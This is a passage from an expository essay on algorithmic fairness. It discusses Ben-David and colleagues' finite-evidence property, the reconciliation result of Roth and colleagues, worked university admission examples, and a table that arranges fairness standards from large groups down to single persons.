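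The result is still valuable because the number of examples it needs does not depend on how much detail the records contain about each person, and because a person who distrusts a model can challenge it by proposing another. However, its guarantee covers only most people. After reconciliation, two models might agree to within one percentage point about 99 per cent of the population, and someone called Kasey might be in the remaining 1 per cent. Roth and colleagues admit that they can say nothing about Kasey's true probability. Since there would be few such cases, they suggest that an institution could send them to a panel of experts or use the more favourable prediction.

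### Proof from a few named people

Ben-David and colleagues argue that individual and group standards differ in the evidence needed to support a complaint. A rejected applicant has a convincing case if a friend from the same school got in with lower grades. A standard has what they call the k-finite evidence property if, whenever a rule is unfair by that standard, some set of at most k people is enough to prove it. Any other rule that treats those people as the first rule did must also be unfair, no matter who else applies or how the others are treated.

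The Lipschitz condition and meritocratic fairness have this property with k = 2. Ben-David and colleagues also propose a standard that can need a larger k, under which a university must admit anyone whose features lie between those of people it admits. If applicants are plotted on a chart by two marks, a rejected applicant may lie inside a triangle formed by three admitted ones, and those four people prove the violation. With d features, the proof never needs more than d + 2 people. Statistical parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds do not have the property for any k, because adding people can make unequal rates equal.

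Under Policy B, Adams and Young alone prove a violation of the Lipschitz condition, and no additional applicants can change that. Under Policy A, the university admits 30 of the 40 qualified blue men and 10 of the 40 qualified blue women. This violates equal opportunity between the two groups, but even all 80 cases together don't prove that the violation would remain if more people applied. If another 80 qualified blue women applied and all were admitted, both groups would have an admission rate of 75 per cent.

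Yet Policy A also violates the Lipschitz condition, and a rejected blue woman can prove it by pointing to an equally qualified blue man who got in. Some rejected blue women could do the same under Policy B. Such a pair proves that the university treated two similar people differently, but not that colour or sex played a part. Only the admission rates show that Policy A disadvantages blue women as a group.

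Ben-David and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of evidence by counting how many members of each group can show that they were mistreated. In this example, those are the qualified applicants whom the university rejected while admitting others who were no better qualified. Under Policy A, they make up 30 per cent of blue women and green men but 10 per cent of blue men and green women. Under Policy B, they make up 20 per cent of every intersection. The count distinguishes the two policies and identifies the people who are owed a remedy.

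Naming a few people is not always enough to settle a complaint of individual unfairness. People must first agree on who is similar or better qualified. If the rule involves chance, the evidence must also include the applicants' chances of being selected, because a list of winners and losers cannot show that a lottery was unfair.

Whether a standard has the finite-evidence property also depends partly on how finely it divides people. Statistical parity lacks the property for large groups but has it for groups of one, where any two people with different chances are enough to prove a violation. Metric multifairness has it for single pairs but generally lacks it for larger comparisons. So we can't conclude from this property alone that individual and group fairness differ in kind.

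Ben-David and colleagues also require fairness to involve a comparison, which separates the standards more sharply. Under this requirement, a rule applied to a single person can be mistaken but not unfair. They do not classify calibration, but the version in multicalibration fails the requirement. If an algorithm predicts 0.2 for someone whose true probability is 0.8, the prediction is wrong whatever it predicts for others. That person has a serious complaint about being misjudged, which is different from a complaint about being treated worse than an equal.

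The case for a single scale is strongest when actual qualification determines who counts as similar. If equally qualified people are at distance 0 and all others at distance 1, the Lipschitz condition requires all qualified people to have the same chance as each other, and likewise all unqualified people. Equal error rates between groups of one person each require the same, and meritocratic fairness adds only that the qualified must not have the lower chance. The two limits differ once someone adjusts the metric. An adjusted metric can require the university to give women held back by unjust schooling the same chance as qualified applicants, while meritocratic fairness based on current qualifications permits it to give them no chance.

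Each column of the table below keeps the comparison fixed while the groups become smaller. The bottom row contains four different requirements. A lottery among the qualified in the EQUAL pool satisfies the requirements based on error rates and similarity but violates the one based on decision rates.

| Granularity | Decision rates | Error rates | Calibration | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few large groups | Statistical parity | Equal opportunity or equalised odds | Calibration by group | Metric multifairness between whole groups |
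| Many subgroups | Subgroup fairness for admission rates | Subgroup fairness for false positive or false negative rates | Multicalibration | Metric multifairness over many comparisons |
| Single persons | The same chance for everyone | The same chance for everyone equally qualified | A prediction equal to each person's true probability | The Lipschitz condition |
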